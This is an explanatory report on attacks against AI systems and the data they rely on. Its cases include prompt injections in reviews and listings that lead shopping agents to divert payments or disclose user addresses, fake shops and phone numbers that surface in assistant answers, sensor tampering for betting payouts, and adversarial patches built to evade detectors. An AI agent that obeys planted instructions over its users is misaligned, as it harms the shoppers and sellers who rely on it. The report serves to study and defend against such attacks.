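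Between Podqi's two rounds of questions, both in September, the share of risky answers fell from 12% to 7%. The assistants may have improved, or the search results may have changed. Either way, a figure from such a test can go out of date within weeks. The test used prepared questions, and Antipov notes that it can't show how many real shoppers followed the links or lost money.

Scammers have good reason to keep trying. Netcraft cites Fudan University research which found that AI search engines filter out 99.78% of traditional search spam, but that methods designed for AI search double the rate at which manipulated content reaches the answers. If that means double the 0.22% that would otherwise get through, about four of every 1,000 planted pages would reach an answer.

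Fake shops have also become easier to make because AI greatly simplifies building websites, Harrison Tang, co-founder of the data company Spokeo, told CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026). Spokeo had found 65 online shops imitating 60 brands by mid-November 2026. Some scammers target brands whose customers no longer know where to shop. After the British shoe retailer Russell & Bromley collapsed and Next took it over, scammers built imitation websites that appeared in ChatGPT's shopping results, as Okpanachi describes in *Fake Retail Sites Slip Into ChatGPT Shopping Results*.

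### When the assistant also pays

Someone who gets a link from a chatbot can check the web address before entering a card number. A shopping agent chooses the product and completes the purchase itself, so the shopper may never check the address. Bisaha (2026), in *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping*, reports that 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for their holiday shopping over Black Friday weekend. Many of them probably wanted only advice, so the share who let an agent pay is likely much smaller.

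In 2025, Microsoft and Arizona State University studied AI shopping agents in Magentic Marketplace, a simulation in which 100 buyer agents and 300 seller agents traded with fake money. According to Sumsub (2025), a company that sells fraud prevention, the buyers tended to accept the first offer that was good enough rather than compare the rest. A dishonest seller can exploit this by replying quickly, whatever the quality of the product.

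Microsoft tested six manipulation strategies, including fake credentials and reviews, scare stories about competitors, and planted commands. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every strategy, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave way only to the most aggressive commands. With OpenAI's GPT-4o and two small open models, planted commands diverted all payments to the dishonest seller. The two small models also paid more to sellers who merely invented awards or happy customers. The OECD's *Microsoft's AI Agents in Simulated Marketplace Fall for Scams and Show Vulnerabilities* (2025) classes the study as background information rather than an incident, because it was a simulation and harmed nobody.

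Fake awards and reviews work only if such signals influence agents. Researchers measured this with ACES, a shopping simulator for randomised trials. Because the trials are randomised, if an agent buys a product more often in one position than in another, the position must be the cause. The agents had strong position biases, which differed between providers and even between versions of a model. They tended to avoid products with a "sponsored" tag and prefer those that the platform endorsed. The effect of price, ratings and reviews on their choices varied sharply from model to model.

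Preferring an endorsed product makes sense if the endorsement is real. A seller normally can't award itself the platform's tag, but it can add a similar badge to its product photo. An agent that reads the photo might not notice that the seller added the badge.

The ACES trials also found that agents often concentrate their purchases on a few products. Suppose a shop sells ten similar kettles, one of them fake. If 1,000 human customers spread their purchases evenly, 100 of them buy the fake. But if 1,000 copies of one agent all make the same choice, either all of them buy the fake or none do. A fraudster who learns what kind of listing a popular agent tends to choose could reach many customers with one listing, at least until an update changes how the agent chooses.

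Newer models have replaced those in the Magentic test, but later tests still found serious weaknesses. In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) present StakeBench, which tests agents in a working copy of an online shop. The attacker could plant instructions only where an ordinary reviewer or seller can write, such as reviews and product details. The researchers combined two agent programs with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Attacks succeeded in between 41.67% and 68.59% of the 468 runs with each combination.

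StakeBench tested indirect prompt injections rather than false listings, but it also shows why users might not notice an attack. Attacks aimed at the user succeeded in about half of the runs and usually did not disrupt the shopping task. For example, a customer who gets the kettle they asked for has no reason to suspect that the agent also disclosed their address. If a planted review steers the agent to one product, the customer may even be satisfied, while the other sellers lose a sale.

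A test from November 2026 comes closest to an ordinary false listing. Manic (2026), in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, reports that nine models went Christmas shopping 6,156 times and bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of the runs. Only Claude Opus never bought it. If each model had the same number of runs, Claude Opus had about 680, and the other eight bought the fake deal in about 42% of theirs on average.

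That is a strong result for Claude Opus, and it is consistent with Claude Sonnet 4's resistance in the Magentic test. However, hundreds of runs with similar fake deals are less informative than the same number with different frauds. The deal was also obviously fake. An agent that has learned to reject prices that are too good to be true may still buy from a copied shop with normal prices.

Capability alone doesn't seem to protect agents. One test with 700 web tasks used dark patterns, which are page designs that manipulate visitors. They steered agents to a bad outcome more than 70% of the time, compared with 31% for people. Larger models and those that reasoned for longer were more susceptible. The difference between Claude Opus and the other models may therefore come more from how developers train a model to treat suspicious offers than from its general ability.

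### Wrong numbers without an attacker

Assistants also give out wrong numbers when nobody is trying to deceive them. For example, chatbots gave out a Spanish engineer's phone number as a pharmacy's, and no attacker has been reported. Callers don't reach the pharmacy, just as they wouldn't with a planted number, but the engineer isn't trying to take their money and there are no planted pages to remove.

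Such errors appear to be common. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, asked seven AI models 178 questions about brands and reported that the phone number was wrong 36% of the time. That figure may be too high. The models gave a number for 91% of the questions, and 64% matched the brand's customer service page, so the 36% seems to include the 9% with no number. That would also explain how the least accurate model, ChatGPT, could score 68%, which is higher than the overall 64%. Some of the numbers that didn't match may also have been real ones for other departments.

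These ordinary errors make attacks hard to measure. If more than a quarter of the phone numbers don't match even without an attack, a planted number doesn't stand out. To identify one, a researcher has to find the page it came from and find out who answers when it's called.

Scammers can also exploit mistakes that assistants make on their own. In an earlier test, from 2025, Netcraft found that 34% of the websites in assistants' answers did not belong to the brand the user had asked about. Many of the addresses were unclaimed, and models had made some of them up. Anyone could have registered such an address, built a fake login page there and waited for the assistant to send visitors. Scammers could do the same with the regional shops that assistants invented in Podqi's test.

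## What happens when money depends on a single sensor or record?

When a payment depends on one thermometer or one map, somebody can profit by changing the record instead of predicting it correctly. Two American ranchers did this with rain gauges, and French investigators suspect that someone did it with a thermometer at France's busiest airport. In the cases below, people or simple software used the data as if it were true, and nothing suggests that an AI system was the target. But AI systems that act on live data often depend on similar records.

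### Two warm evenings in Paris

Polymarket is a website where people bet on future events by buying shares that each pay $1 if a given outcome happens. Until April 2026, it settled bets on the highest daily temperature in Paris with readings from one station run by Météo-France, the national weather service, at Charles de Gaulle Airport.

On 6 April, the temperature there stayed around 18°C all afternoon, suddenly rose to 22°C at about 7 p.m., and then fell again, according to Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*. On 15 April, it reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and was falling when it jumped again, from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026).

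Some bettors made large profits on those days. DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather* describes an account less than 30 days old that bet $735 on a high of 21°C on 6 April and won nearly $14,000. Press reports disagree about this win. Kennedy and colleagues write that the winning bet was on 22°C, while Mealha, in *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?*, puts one user's profit that day at almost €30,000.

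The best-documented win came on 15 April, when a user called xX25Xx made a profit of $21,398 by betting $119 that the day's highest temperature would not be 18°C, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). To make that much, xX25Xx must have paid about half a cent per share, so other bettors were almost certain the high would be 18°C.

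### Was it a hairdryer?

The strongest public evidence of tampering is that no other weather station in the area recorded the spike that preceded xX25Xx's win, according to the analytics firm Bubblemaps. Humidity at the airport also dropped abruptly on 15 April. Heating air by 5°C without adding moisture lowers its relative humidity by about a quarter, for example from 60% to 44%, so a heater beside the sensor would cause a drop like this. A gust of warm, dry air would too, but it would probably have reached neighbouring stations.

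Météo-France also has unpublished evidence. It told DL News that its complaint to the airport police rested on an analysis of the data and on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments", but did not explain what its technicians had found.

The hairdryer is an unverified theory from online forums, where others suggested a lighter. The theory is plausible because the sensor is on a public road, according to Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets*. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who reported the odd readings to Météo-France, said a portable heat source held near the sensor for a few minutes could raise the reading by several degrees "without leaving any obvious trace". If he is right, a hairdryer alone might not explain the physical findings. Somebody may have handled the instrument or used another method.

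The winning bets don't show who did it. xX25Xx's bet was suspicious because it was 20 times larger than the user's typical bet, but that typical bet was only about $6. Another account turned $500 into more than $3,000 by betting on 22°C on 15 April. It paid up to 17 cents per share, a high price for a temperature about three degrees above the afternoon's peak. The buyer may have seen the jump in the live data and bought before the price caught up.

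Suspicious winnings can also come from inside information. In January 2026, hours before US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, someone used a new account to bet more than $30,000 that he would lose power, and received over $436,000. The bettor is suspected of knowing about the capture in advance, whereas in the Paris case someone is suspected of causing a false reading.

### The payouts and the investigation

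Members of Infoclimat, a French weather association, reported the first spike to Météo-France, apparently the same evening. But bets still depended on the airport station's readings nine days later, when the second spike occurred. The contracts for those two days attracted about $1.4 million in bets, and each had more than double the usual volume for a Paris temperature contract that month.

On 19 April, Polymarket switched from the suspect station to one at another airport, Paris-Le Bourget, but Paris bets still depended on a single station. Mealha reports that Polymarket did not cancel the earlier contracts or refund anyone, although it had delayed settling some other bets until it could clarify the facts or the rules.

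The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May and assigned it to OFAC, a French cybercrime police office, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) by ANJ, the French gambling regulator. ANJ says the case revealed that Polymarket did not verify the identities of its French and European users. This could make the bettors hard to trace, and xX25Xx has deleted their account. No arrest or charge appears to have been made public.

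In July, ANJ ordered French internet providers to block Polymarket's website. ANJ mentioned the weather bets, but its legal reason was that the site promoted illegal gambling. 24matins' *Polymarket attaque son blocage en France et relance le bras de fer* (2026) reports that in August Polymarket announced a legal challenge to the block.

Météo-France's complaint alleges tampering with the operation of an automated data processing system, a computer crime punishable in France by up to five years in prison and a fine of €150,000. If the case reaches trial, a court may have to decide whether someone who heats the air around a sensor with a hairdryer, without touching a computer, has interfered with the system that records its readings. Chinese courts have already ruled on a similar question about air monitors.

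### Cotton in the air monitors of Xi'an

In February and March 2016, environmental officials in Xi'an, a city in central China, stuffed cotton yarn into the sampler of an air-quality station. The cotton blocked some of the pollution, so the station reported cleaner air than people were breathing. The officials could get in easily because one of them had kept a key when the station moved to a new site.

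The officials stood to gain from a better ranking rather than a bet. The environment ministry used the station's data to rank 74 cities by air quality, so low readings made their city look better. The national monitoring centre noticed during a routine review that the readings were much too low, and its inspectors found the tampering. By then, the station had been sending false hourly readings to a public website for weeks.

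A court in Xi'an convicted the officials of damaging a computer information system and sentenced them to between 15 and 22 months in prison. China's Supreme People's Court later made the case a guide for other courts. It reasoned that the monitoring equipment is part of a computer system, so blocking the sampler and seriously distorting the data interferes with that system, even if nobody changes the software.

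### Covered rain gauges in Colorado

In 2016 and 2017, two ranchers from Springfield, Colorado, tampered with rain gauges to collect money from a federal insurance programme. The insurance paid when an area's rainfall index fell below its usual level. Ranchers didn't have to prove that they had lost any grass or cattle.

This is parametric insurance, which pays out when a measurement meets a set condition. It is cheap to run because nobody has to inspect the damage, but an inspection could reveal a false measurement. An inspector who saw green pasture would have questioned the reported drought. Hallali noticed the Paris readings so quickly because his company certifies weather data from Charles de Gaulle for this kind of policy.

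The index combined readings from several gauges, so the ranchers could not rely on changing just one. They worked across southeastern Colorado and western Kansas, covering some gauges with objects such as cake pans and cutting the wires of others. A covered gauge shows zero, as it would on a dry day, so the tampering is harder to spot in the data than a sudden jump. But government employees found the covers and cut wires.

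Both men pleaded guilty to conspiracy. One received six months in prison and the other received two. They agreed to pay $3.1 million in restitution and $3.5 million to settle civil claims, about $6.6 million in total.

### An edited map of the front line in Ukraine

The Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, publishes an online map of the front line in Ukraine. Polymarket used it to settle a bet on whether Russia would capture the town of Myrnohrad by 15 November 2025. The answer would be yes if the map showed a particular road junction under Russian control.

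Around the time the bet was due to settle, the map changed to show a Russian capture. The change was gone by the next morning, but the people who had bet on a capture still won. The news site 404 Media, which drew attention to the edit, reported returns of up to 33,000%, or more than $300 for each dollar bet.

The institute confirmed that somebody had made an unauthorised edit and said it strongly disapproved of people using its maps to bet on the war. It did not publicly connect the edit to the bet. The timing makes a connection likely, but it is impossible to confirm without knowing who made the edit and whether they or a friend had bet. No criminal charge appears to have followed.

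Here someone with access to the map changed the record itself rather than a sensor reading, so comparing instruments would not have revealed the problem. A news article can be a target in the same way. Insurance Journal mentions an Israeli journalist who said that Polymarket users had pressured him to change a story about missile strikes outside Jerusalem.

### What made tampering worthwhile

Four conditions recur in these cases, although not every case meets all of them.

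| Case | Did one source decide the outcome? | How hard was access? | What was there to gain? | Did the false data take effect before anyone stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris thermometer (suspected) | Yes | Easy, if heat from outside was enough | $21,398 from one bet of $119 | Yes, and the payouts stood |
| Xi'an air monitor | No, but it was one of a limited number for the city | Easy for officials with a key | A better place in a ranking | Yes, hourly readings went online at once |
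| Colorado rain gauges | No, several gauges counted | Easy, but spread over a large area | Insurance payments in the millions | Yes, the insurance paid |
| Ukraine map (motive unproven) | Yes | Hard for outsiders, easy for someone with editing rights | Up to about $330 per dollar bet | Yes, and the payouts stood |

Using several sources did not protect the insurance programme, because the ranchers could reach enough of them and the payments were large enough to justify the driving. In Paris, by contrast, the median reading from three nearby stations would hardly have changed if only one station's reading had jumped.

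Early detection did not help the people who lost money in the Paris case either, because Infoclimat's members could report a false reading but could not stop a payout. To prevent such losses, whoever controls the settlement has to look at the evidence before paying out. According to Mealha, Polymarket had no internal way to check the station's data.

### Do the same conditions hold for AI systems?

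Cheap access is common. Anyone can stand beside a road with a printed sign, and anyone can post a support number online.

Systems differ in how much they depend on one source. The household robot that picked up a sticker acted on one saved label. Google's traffic estimates use data from many phones, which should make them harder to manipulate, although Simon Weckert did it with a cart full of phones. AI assistants read several web pages, but these can all be copies of one scammer's post.

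The attacker's gain differs even more. A fake locksmith or airline support line makes money directly from its victims. Somebody who alters a road sign usually earns nothing, which may be one reason why no such attacks have been confirmed on public roads. But betting can create a reason to tamper. A thief has little to gain from a weather station until a website starts taking bets on its readings. If a website took bets on how many robotaxis would get stuck in San Francisco on a given day, a bettor could make a lot of money by using a few traffic cones to stop the cars.

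AI systems often act before anyone can check the data, because speed is one of the main reasons to use them. The national centre in China took weeks to find the cotton, and Infoclimat's members took a few hours to notice the first spike, but a shopping agent can pay in seconds and a car has to react to a sign at once. A collision can't be undone, though a bank may reverse a card payment to a fake shop.

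An AI system also needs to know what its data will be used for. Suppose one AI agent bet on the temperature in Paris and another helped to plan takeoffs. On the evening of 15 April, the betting agent would have done best to accept the false 22°C, because that reading decided who got paid. If it had worked out the real temperature from nearby stations and bet on that, it would have lost. The agent planning takeoffs would have needed the real temperature. Hallali warned that pilots and air traffic controllers use the station's data for takeoffs and landings, so a reading falsified for a bet could endanger people who had no part in the bet.

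## How well can these attacks be detected?

Detectors catch many known attacks in laboratory tests, including computed patterns and large groups of simulated phones. They do much worse when the attacker knows how they work or when the attack looks like something ordinary. Attacks are also rare, so even an accurate detector can raise far more false alarms than true ones.

### Unusual texture

Computed patches often contain busy patterns that rarely occur on clothes or road signs. Patch detectors look for these patterns and cover or smooth them before the vision model processes the picture. Some detectors follow a fixed rule, such as marking areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. Others use a second neural network trained to recognise patches.

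*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 defences against patches from 13 attacks. It measured how well 11 object detectors still found people, using average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards correct detections and penalises false ones. Without a defence, the detectors averaged 30.7 against patches designed to hide people. The three best defences raised this to about 76, but they helped much less against patches that look like ordinary pictures.

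| Attack | No defence | With NAPGuard | With NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 36.6 | 79.2 | 68.0 |
| AdvPatch | 33.9 | 74.4 | 72.3 |
| GNAP (natural-looking) | 73.5 | 81.3 | 80.5 |
| DM-NAP (natural-looking) | 71.2 | 74.0 | 81.3 |

The natural-looking patches also hid fewer people to begin with, so the defences had less to restore. Training on a wider range of patches helped too, raising NAPGuard's score against DM-NAP from 71.4 to 85.7. Results were uneven for patches left out of the training. Against one of these, a defence called SAC improved from 4.2 to 71.3, while another, Adyolo, improved only from 18.3 to 22.4.

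The researchers also printed 30 patches and photographed them from up to 9 metres away. Defences that had worked on image files generally worked on these photographs too, though all of them did worst when the camera faced the patch nearly head-on. One of the best, PAD, sometimes wrongly flagged people as patches.

An attacker who knows the defence can design a patch to get past it. For example, a smoother pattern can defeat a rule that flags sharp differences between pixels. Zheng and colleagues found that such patches easily bypassed the defence SAC. Another defence, PAD, held up fairly well because it uses a large, complex model that is hard to optimise against, but it takes about 30 seconds per picture, which is far too long for a moving car.

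*AdvSerial* (2026) describes an attack on pedestrian detectors mounted on infrastructure. The attack avoids the concentrated signals that usually reveal patches. NAPGuard, the defence that located patches most accurately in the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, flagged only one of 525 real-world images of the attack.

### Changes between frames

Real objects rarely appear or vanish between two camera frames, so a detector can look for sudden changes. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) applies this idea to cars that share lidar data with each other. It compares successive frames by dividing the number of objects detected in both by the number detected in either. If a car detects nine objects in each frame and eight are the same, the similarity is 8/10, or 0.8. In the tests, similarity was normally about 0.8 and often fell well below 0.3 under three kinds of attack.

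These were digital attacks, though, which can disturb each frame differently. A printed board looks much the same from one frame to the next, so it should cause less flicker.

A system can also use several frames to correct an error without raising an alarm. In *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles*, Joshi, Koda and Phadke (2026) combined two cameras, image filters and a vote over five to seven frames. On 100 one-second test sequences, the share of altered signs and lights that the system missed or misread fell from 37.4% to 18.2%. These alterations included rain, glare and dirt as well as attacks. For attackers who knew the defence, the success rate fell only from 42.1% to 26.4%.

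The vote across camera frames covers about a fifth of a second, which helps against a brief reflection but less against a sticker that stays in view throughout the approach. A longer vote would delay emergency braking, and it would still give the wrong result if the sticker caused errors in most frames.

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker can avoid sudden changes. The attack targets a drone that follows a person at a constant distance by keeping them the same size in its camera image. The person opens an umbrella with a computed pattern, which makes the tracking software draw too small a box around them. The drone reacts as if the person were moving away and flies closer. In physical tests on a drone whose tracking model the researchers knew, this always brought the drone close enough to be captured, crashed or attacked in other ways. The attack also worked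 on three commercial drones.

Consistency checks could catch earlier attacks on tracking software, so Xie and colleagues designed an attack that gets past current checks by keeping the false box plausible in position and size from one frame to the next. *AdvSerial* similarly reports that a detector that combines successive frames filtered out older attacks whose effects varied between frames, but not the paper's new attack, whose effect was steady.

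### Models and sensors that disagree

A pattern computed to fool one model may affect another differently. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, run two models on the same camera image. One draws boxes around objects and the other traces their outlines. For each model, the researchers calculate the share of its detections that match the other's in both place and label, then combine the two shares into a consistency score:

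*C* = 2 × *C*_box × *C*_outline / (*C*_box + *C*_outline)

If the first model finds ten objects, the second finds eight, and six objects match, the matches make up 0.6 of the first model's objects and 0.75 of the second's, and the score is 0.67. A score below a chosen threshold triggers an alarm. A threshold of 0.75 would cause false alarms in the tests, while one of 0.2 would miss attacks.

One detection method looks for disagreement between two models. It was tested with 30 pairs of models on 1,000 street scenes, mostly against digital attacks. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that the method rates a randomly chosen attacked picture as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would score 50%. Every pair scored above 85%, most above 95%, and the best reached 99.9%. Some attacks severely degraded both models' output, but the method still detected them because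 the two models made different mistakes. It also detected a printed patch on a traffic sign.

In each of the main tests, the attacker designed the pattern to fool only one of the two models. An attacker who made both models detect the same false object would get a high consistency score and trigger no alarm.

Separate sensors provide a stronger check, since an attacker may have to deceive each one. *AD²* (2026) trains a detector to compare cameras with overlapping views, as well as successive frames. In Paris, the airport's reading looked suspicious because nearby weather stations had not recorded the spike. But a car often has no second kind of sensor that can check a road sign. Chen and colleagues point out that the camera is the only sensor on a car that can read signs or see the colour of a traffic light. There appears to be no published test of how well lidar could expose an altered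 sign. Lidar could reveal that a stop sign is printed on a shirt, but not whether a real sign should read 35 or 85.

### Phones that never meet

A false phone position has no visual texture to check, and an attacker can make a simulated phone move as smoothly as a real car. However, a simulated phone can't easily come physically close to a real one. In *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2016) first showed that Waze, a navigation app owned by Google, was easy to deceive, then used this limitation of simulated phones to build a defence.

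The researchers began with software that imitates a complete phone and gave it false positions. On empty roads, one slow simulated car always made Waze show a traffic jam. To avoid affecting real drivers, they worked at night in remote areas and stopped whenever another Waze user came near.

They then sent groups of slow and fast simulated cars past the same spot to work out how Waze combined conflicting reports. The speed it displayed matched this formula:

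*S* = (*S*_major × *N*_major + *S*_avg × *N*_minor) / (*N*_major + *N*_minor)

Here *N*_major and *N*_minor are the sizes of the larger and smaller groups, *S*_major is the larger group's speed, and *S*_avg is the average speed of all the cars. With three cars at 10 mph and one at 30 mph, the ordinary average is 15 mph, but the formula gives 11.25 mph. Because the majority had extra weight, an attacker could outweigh real drivers by simulating more cars. In one 50-minute test, three slow cars kept a jam on the map although two fast ones passed every ten minutes. Google Maps seems to have worked differently in 2020, when a single real car cleared Simon Weckert's false jam.

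A laptop could run only about ten full phone emulators, so the researchers studied how the Waze app communicated with its servers and replaced each emulator with a short script. One server ran 1,000 of these "ghost riders", which made Waze show a false traffic jam on a Texas highway until the hour-long test ended. False accident reports also spread from Waze to Google Maps, though false jams did not. Because Waze let users see others nearby, ghost riders could also track a real driver's movements.

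The proposed defence builds a graph, or network, of which devices have physically met:

1. When two phones seem to be close together, Waze sends one of them a random name for a temporary Wi-Fi network.
2. That phone broadcasts the name, and the other proves that it is nearby by sending the name back to Waze.
3. Waze records the meeting as a link between the two phones, and repeated meetings strengthen the link.
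4. An algorithm called SybilRank starts from a few trusted points, such as the Wi-Fi networks of known cafés, and spreads trust along the links. Phones that receive little trust for the number of links they have are probably fake.

On a motorway at about 65 mph, the phones completed the Wi-Fi step 98% of the time when the cars were less than 80 metres apart, but less than 10% of the time beyond 140 metres.

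An attacker can invent any number of meetings between fake phones, but can link them to other people's phones only by driving around with at least one real phone, which the researchers call a gateway. All the trust that reaches the fake phones must pass through these gateways.

The researchers tested the ranking in a simulation with 10,000 real users and 1,000 fake ones. With one real phone as a gateway, the AUC stayed above 98% even after the attacker had made 50,000 links to real users. Making the ranking no better than chance took at least 500 gateways, even for an attacker who knew the defence. Smaller groups were somewhat harder to find, with an AUC of 90% for a group of 20 fake phones.

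These results depend on a simulated pattern of meetings, and Wang and colleagues warn that real cities may differ. The ranking also needs a cutoff, and for simplicity the researchers flagged the lowest 10% of devices, or 1,100 of the 11,000. Even with a perfect ranking, this cutoff would flag 100 real users, so a real service would need a better one.

The graph would probably not have exposed Weckert, because his 99 phones were real and could come near other phones. A map service could instead look for many phones that always stay within a metre or two of each other, but this would also flag phones on crowded buses.

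### Can anyone recognise a machine-written review?

People generally can't tell AI-written reviews from real ones. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked 288 British adults to distinguish 25 real Amazon reviews from 25 written by ChatGPT, which had been told to include occasional typos. The participants were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing. They recognised 65.8% of the real reviews but only 35.8% of the fakes. They were suspicious of enthusiastic praise, so they often rejected real five-star reviews and accepted fake negative ones.

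Seven chatbots from early 2025 did no better, with accuracy between 35.6% and 50%. They recognised only about 9% of the fakes, and Grok-3 labelled every review as real. The test used only 50 reviews, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but there is no sign that people or chatbots could do this task well.

Specialised detectors do much better. Jabarian and Imas tested four of them in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) on several kinds of text, including Amazon and restaurant reviews. Epoch AI, a research group, later tested the June 2026 versions of three of these detectors on passages in which newer models imitated a particular author's style.

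| Detector | Human reviews wrongly flagged (2025) | Machine-written reviews missed (2025) | Style imitations missed (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.5–0.8% | 0–2% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 1.0–2.4% | 0.5–7% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 1.7–2.2% | 0–4.5% | 18% |
| RoBERTa (open source) | 31–52% | 17–51% | Not tested |

The 2025 figures show each detector at its best, because Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds that worked best on the same texts they tested. Their Amazon reviews also averaged about 80 words, while Meng and colleagues found an average of only 30 in a random sample of 1,000 reviews from Amazon's most popular category. Chicago Booth, the business school where Jabarian and Imas work, notes that all three commercial detectors were less accurate on passages under 50 words, though Pangram still did well.

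The 2026 test used passages of about 500 words, none of them reviews. All three detectors caught at least 99% of the text that models wrote from a simple prompt. The misses were in text that models wrote after reading five samples of an author's writing. A fraudster could easily supply such samples by copying real reviews.

Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would misjudge some reviews, because a satisfied customer may ask a chatbot to tidy up a review and a fraudster can pay people to write false ones by hand. Platforms therefore also look at how accounts behave. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) cites reports from the review site Trustpilot that it removes about 6% of reviews as fake, and that software finds 82% of these using signs such as unusual activity or coordination between accounts. An account's history can expose even well-written fakes.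 The reviewer "Lance Smith", for example, had supposedly hired 29 electrical firms in cities across the country.

### One hundred altered signs among ten million

Suppose a country has 10 million road signs and somebody has altered 100 of them. A detector catches 99% of altered signs and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. It finds 99 of the altered signs but also flags about 10,000 normal ones. The probability that a flagged sign is really altered is

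99 / (99 + 10,000) ≈ 1%

The detector makes few mistakes per sign, but normal signs outnumber altered ones 100,000 to one, so false alarms can still outnumber true ones. This is called the base-rate problem. For half the alarms to be true, the detector could wrongly flag only about one normal sign in 100,000.

The same detector would work very well on fake reviews if they were as common as Trustpilot's figure suggests. If 6% of 10 million reviews were fake, it would catch 594,000 fakes and wrongly flag 9,400 real reviews, so about 98% of the reviews it flagged would be fake.

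A false alarm rate of 0.1% may be optimistic for a car. *TRIM* (2026) tested monitors that watch for ordinary failures, rather than attacks, in software that locates objects in 3D. When the best monitor was set to catch 80% of failures, its false alarm rate was 50%. When it was set to catch 95%, the rate was 76%. These results show that a monitor for driving software can be far less accurate than the one in the example.

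How much false alarms matter depends on how they are handled. If a person needs one minute to check each flagged photo, checking all 10,099 takes about 170 hours, which is manageable for a mapping company. A car can't wait for a person to check each alarm. If it examined ten frames per second and wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, it would raise 36 false alarms an hour, and braking for each one would be more dangerous than the rare attack.

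A second detector can help if it makes different mistakes. If it were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first one's, it would also flag 98 of the 99 altered signs and only about ten of the 10,000 normal ones. In practice, a sign with graffiti or peeling paint might trigger both detectors, so the improvement would be smaller.

### When an attack looks ordinary

An observation is useful to a detector only if it is more common in attacks than in everyday life. Suppose a busy texture appears on 90% of computed patches but only 0.1% of normal signs. Finding it multiplies the odds of an attack by 900. Now suppose an attacker blocks a robot's path with a chair, but a chair is also in the way in 30% of ordinary rooms. Even if every attacker used a chair, finding one would only about triple the odds of an attack, for example from one in 100,000 to about three in 100,000.

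A board with the word "Proceed" on it passes tests for abnormal texture and for consistency across frames and cameras, and so does a vase on a book. A detector that flags unusual layouts would also flag the harmless null-trap scenes in EnvTrap, which looked about as unusual as the traps.

Making a computed patch look ordinary can weaken it, as with the natural-looking patches that hid fewer people, so an attacker may have to choose between a strong attack and one that is hard to detect. Readable signs and moved objects avoid this trade-off because they work through what the words mean or where the object stands. To recognise them, a system has to judge whether a claim is true or, like the safety module in EnvTrap, predict what an action will cause.

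### What incident records miss

An attack appears in an incident record only if somebody notices the failure, suspects deception and reports it. If only one case in five passed each step, the records would contain one attack in 125. Nobody knows the real proportions, but a driver whose car misses an altered sign may assume it was an ordinary error, and a customer overcharged by a fake airline helpline may blame the airline.

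The evidence can also disappear. An attacker can switch off an infrared lamp after the car passes, and once a robot pulls out the book, people may not remember that the vase was standing on it. An investigator would find a working camera, a normal road or room, and software that made a mistake.

Many of the best-known cases are public because the people responsible wanted attention. Weckert published a video, activists invited reporters to watch them stop robotaxis, and Thomas Germain wrote about the hot dog title he had invented. Fraudsters want to avoid attention, so records based on news reports probably include too many stunts and too few profitable attacks. This doesn't mean that most unexplained failures are attacks, since AI systems also make many mistakes when nobody is attacking them.

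Researchers can study hidden deception by looking for its effect on a large body of data, without identifying any single case. Lerman and colleagues did this with 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024. They compared verified reviews, which Trustpilot links to a confirmed transaction or experience, with unverified ones, which are easier to fake. In the week after OpenAI released a better model or cut its prices, unverified reviews became slightly more negative relative to verified ones. New models accounted for most of the effect.

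The researchers suggest that some firms used the new models to attack competitors. Real customers might also have used them to write complaints, which would produce a similar pattern. Lerman and colleagues consider their estimate a lower bound on AI use because it captures only the change after each release and they could not see reviews that Trustpilot had already removed. If Trustpilot's filters are better at catching fake praise than fake complaints, those removals could also make attacks on competitors look more common than self-promotion even if the opposite were true.

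## What does defence mean when the world itself can be altered?

Any system that responds to the world gives some influence to whoever can change the world. A car that stops at stop signs will also stop at one that somebody put up without permission, even if its software works perfectly. It could avoid this only by ignoring stop signs altogether, which would be far more dangerous.

Defence therefore has the more modest aims of making deception harder, confining it to one place or machine, shortening the time a system relies on a false observation, and limiting the resulting harm. A forged speed limit matters much less if the error stays in one car, lasts only until the next sign and triggers a warning rather than a change of speed.

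### Training a model on attacks

Adversarial training makes a model harder to fool by including attacks in its training. In each round, a program alters the training pictures, within a set limit, to make the current model err as badly as possible. The training software then adjusts the model's weights so that it labels the altered pictures correctly. Overall, it looks for the weights *θ* that minimise

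E[max *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*)]

where *x* is a picture, *y* is its correct label and *L* is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The maximum is over every permitted change *δ*, and E is the average over the training pictures.

Searching for the worst change takes a lot of computing. If the program takes three steps to find it, each round of training needs about four times as much as an ordinary round.

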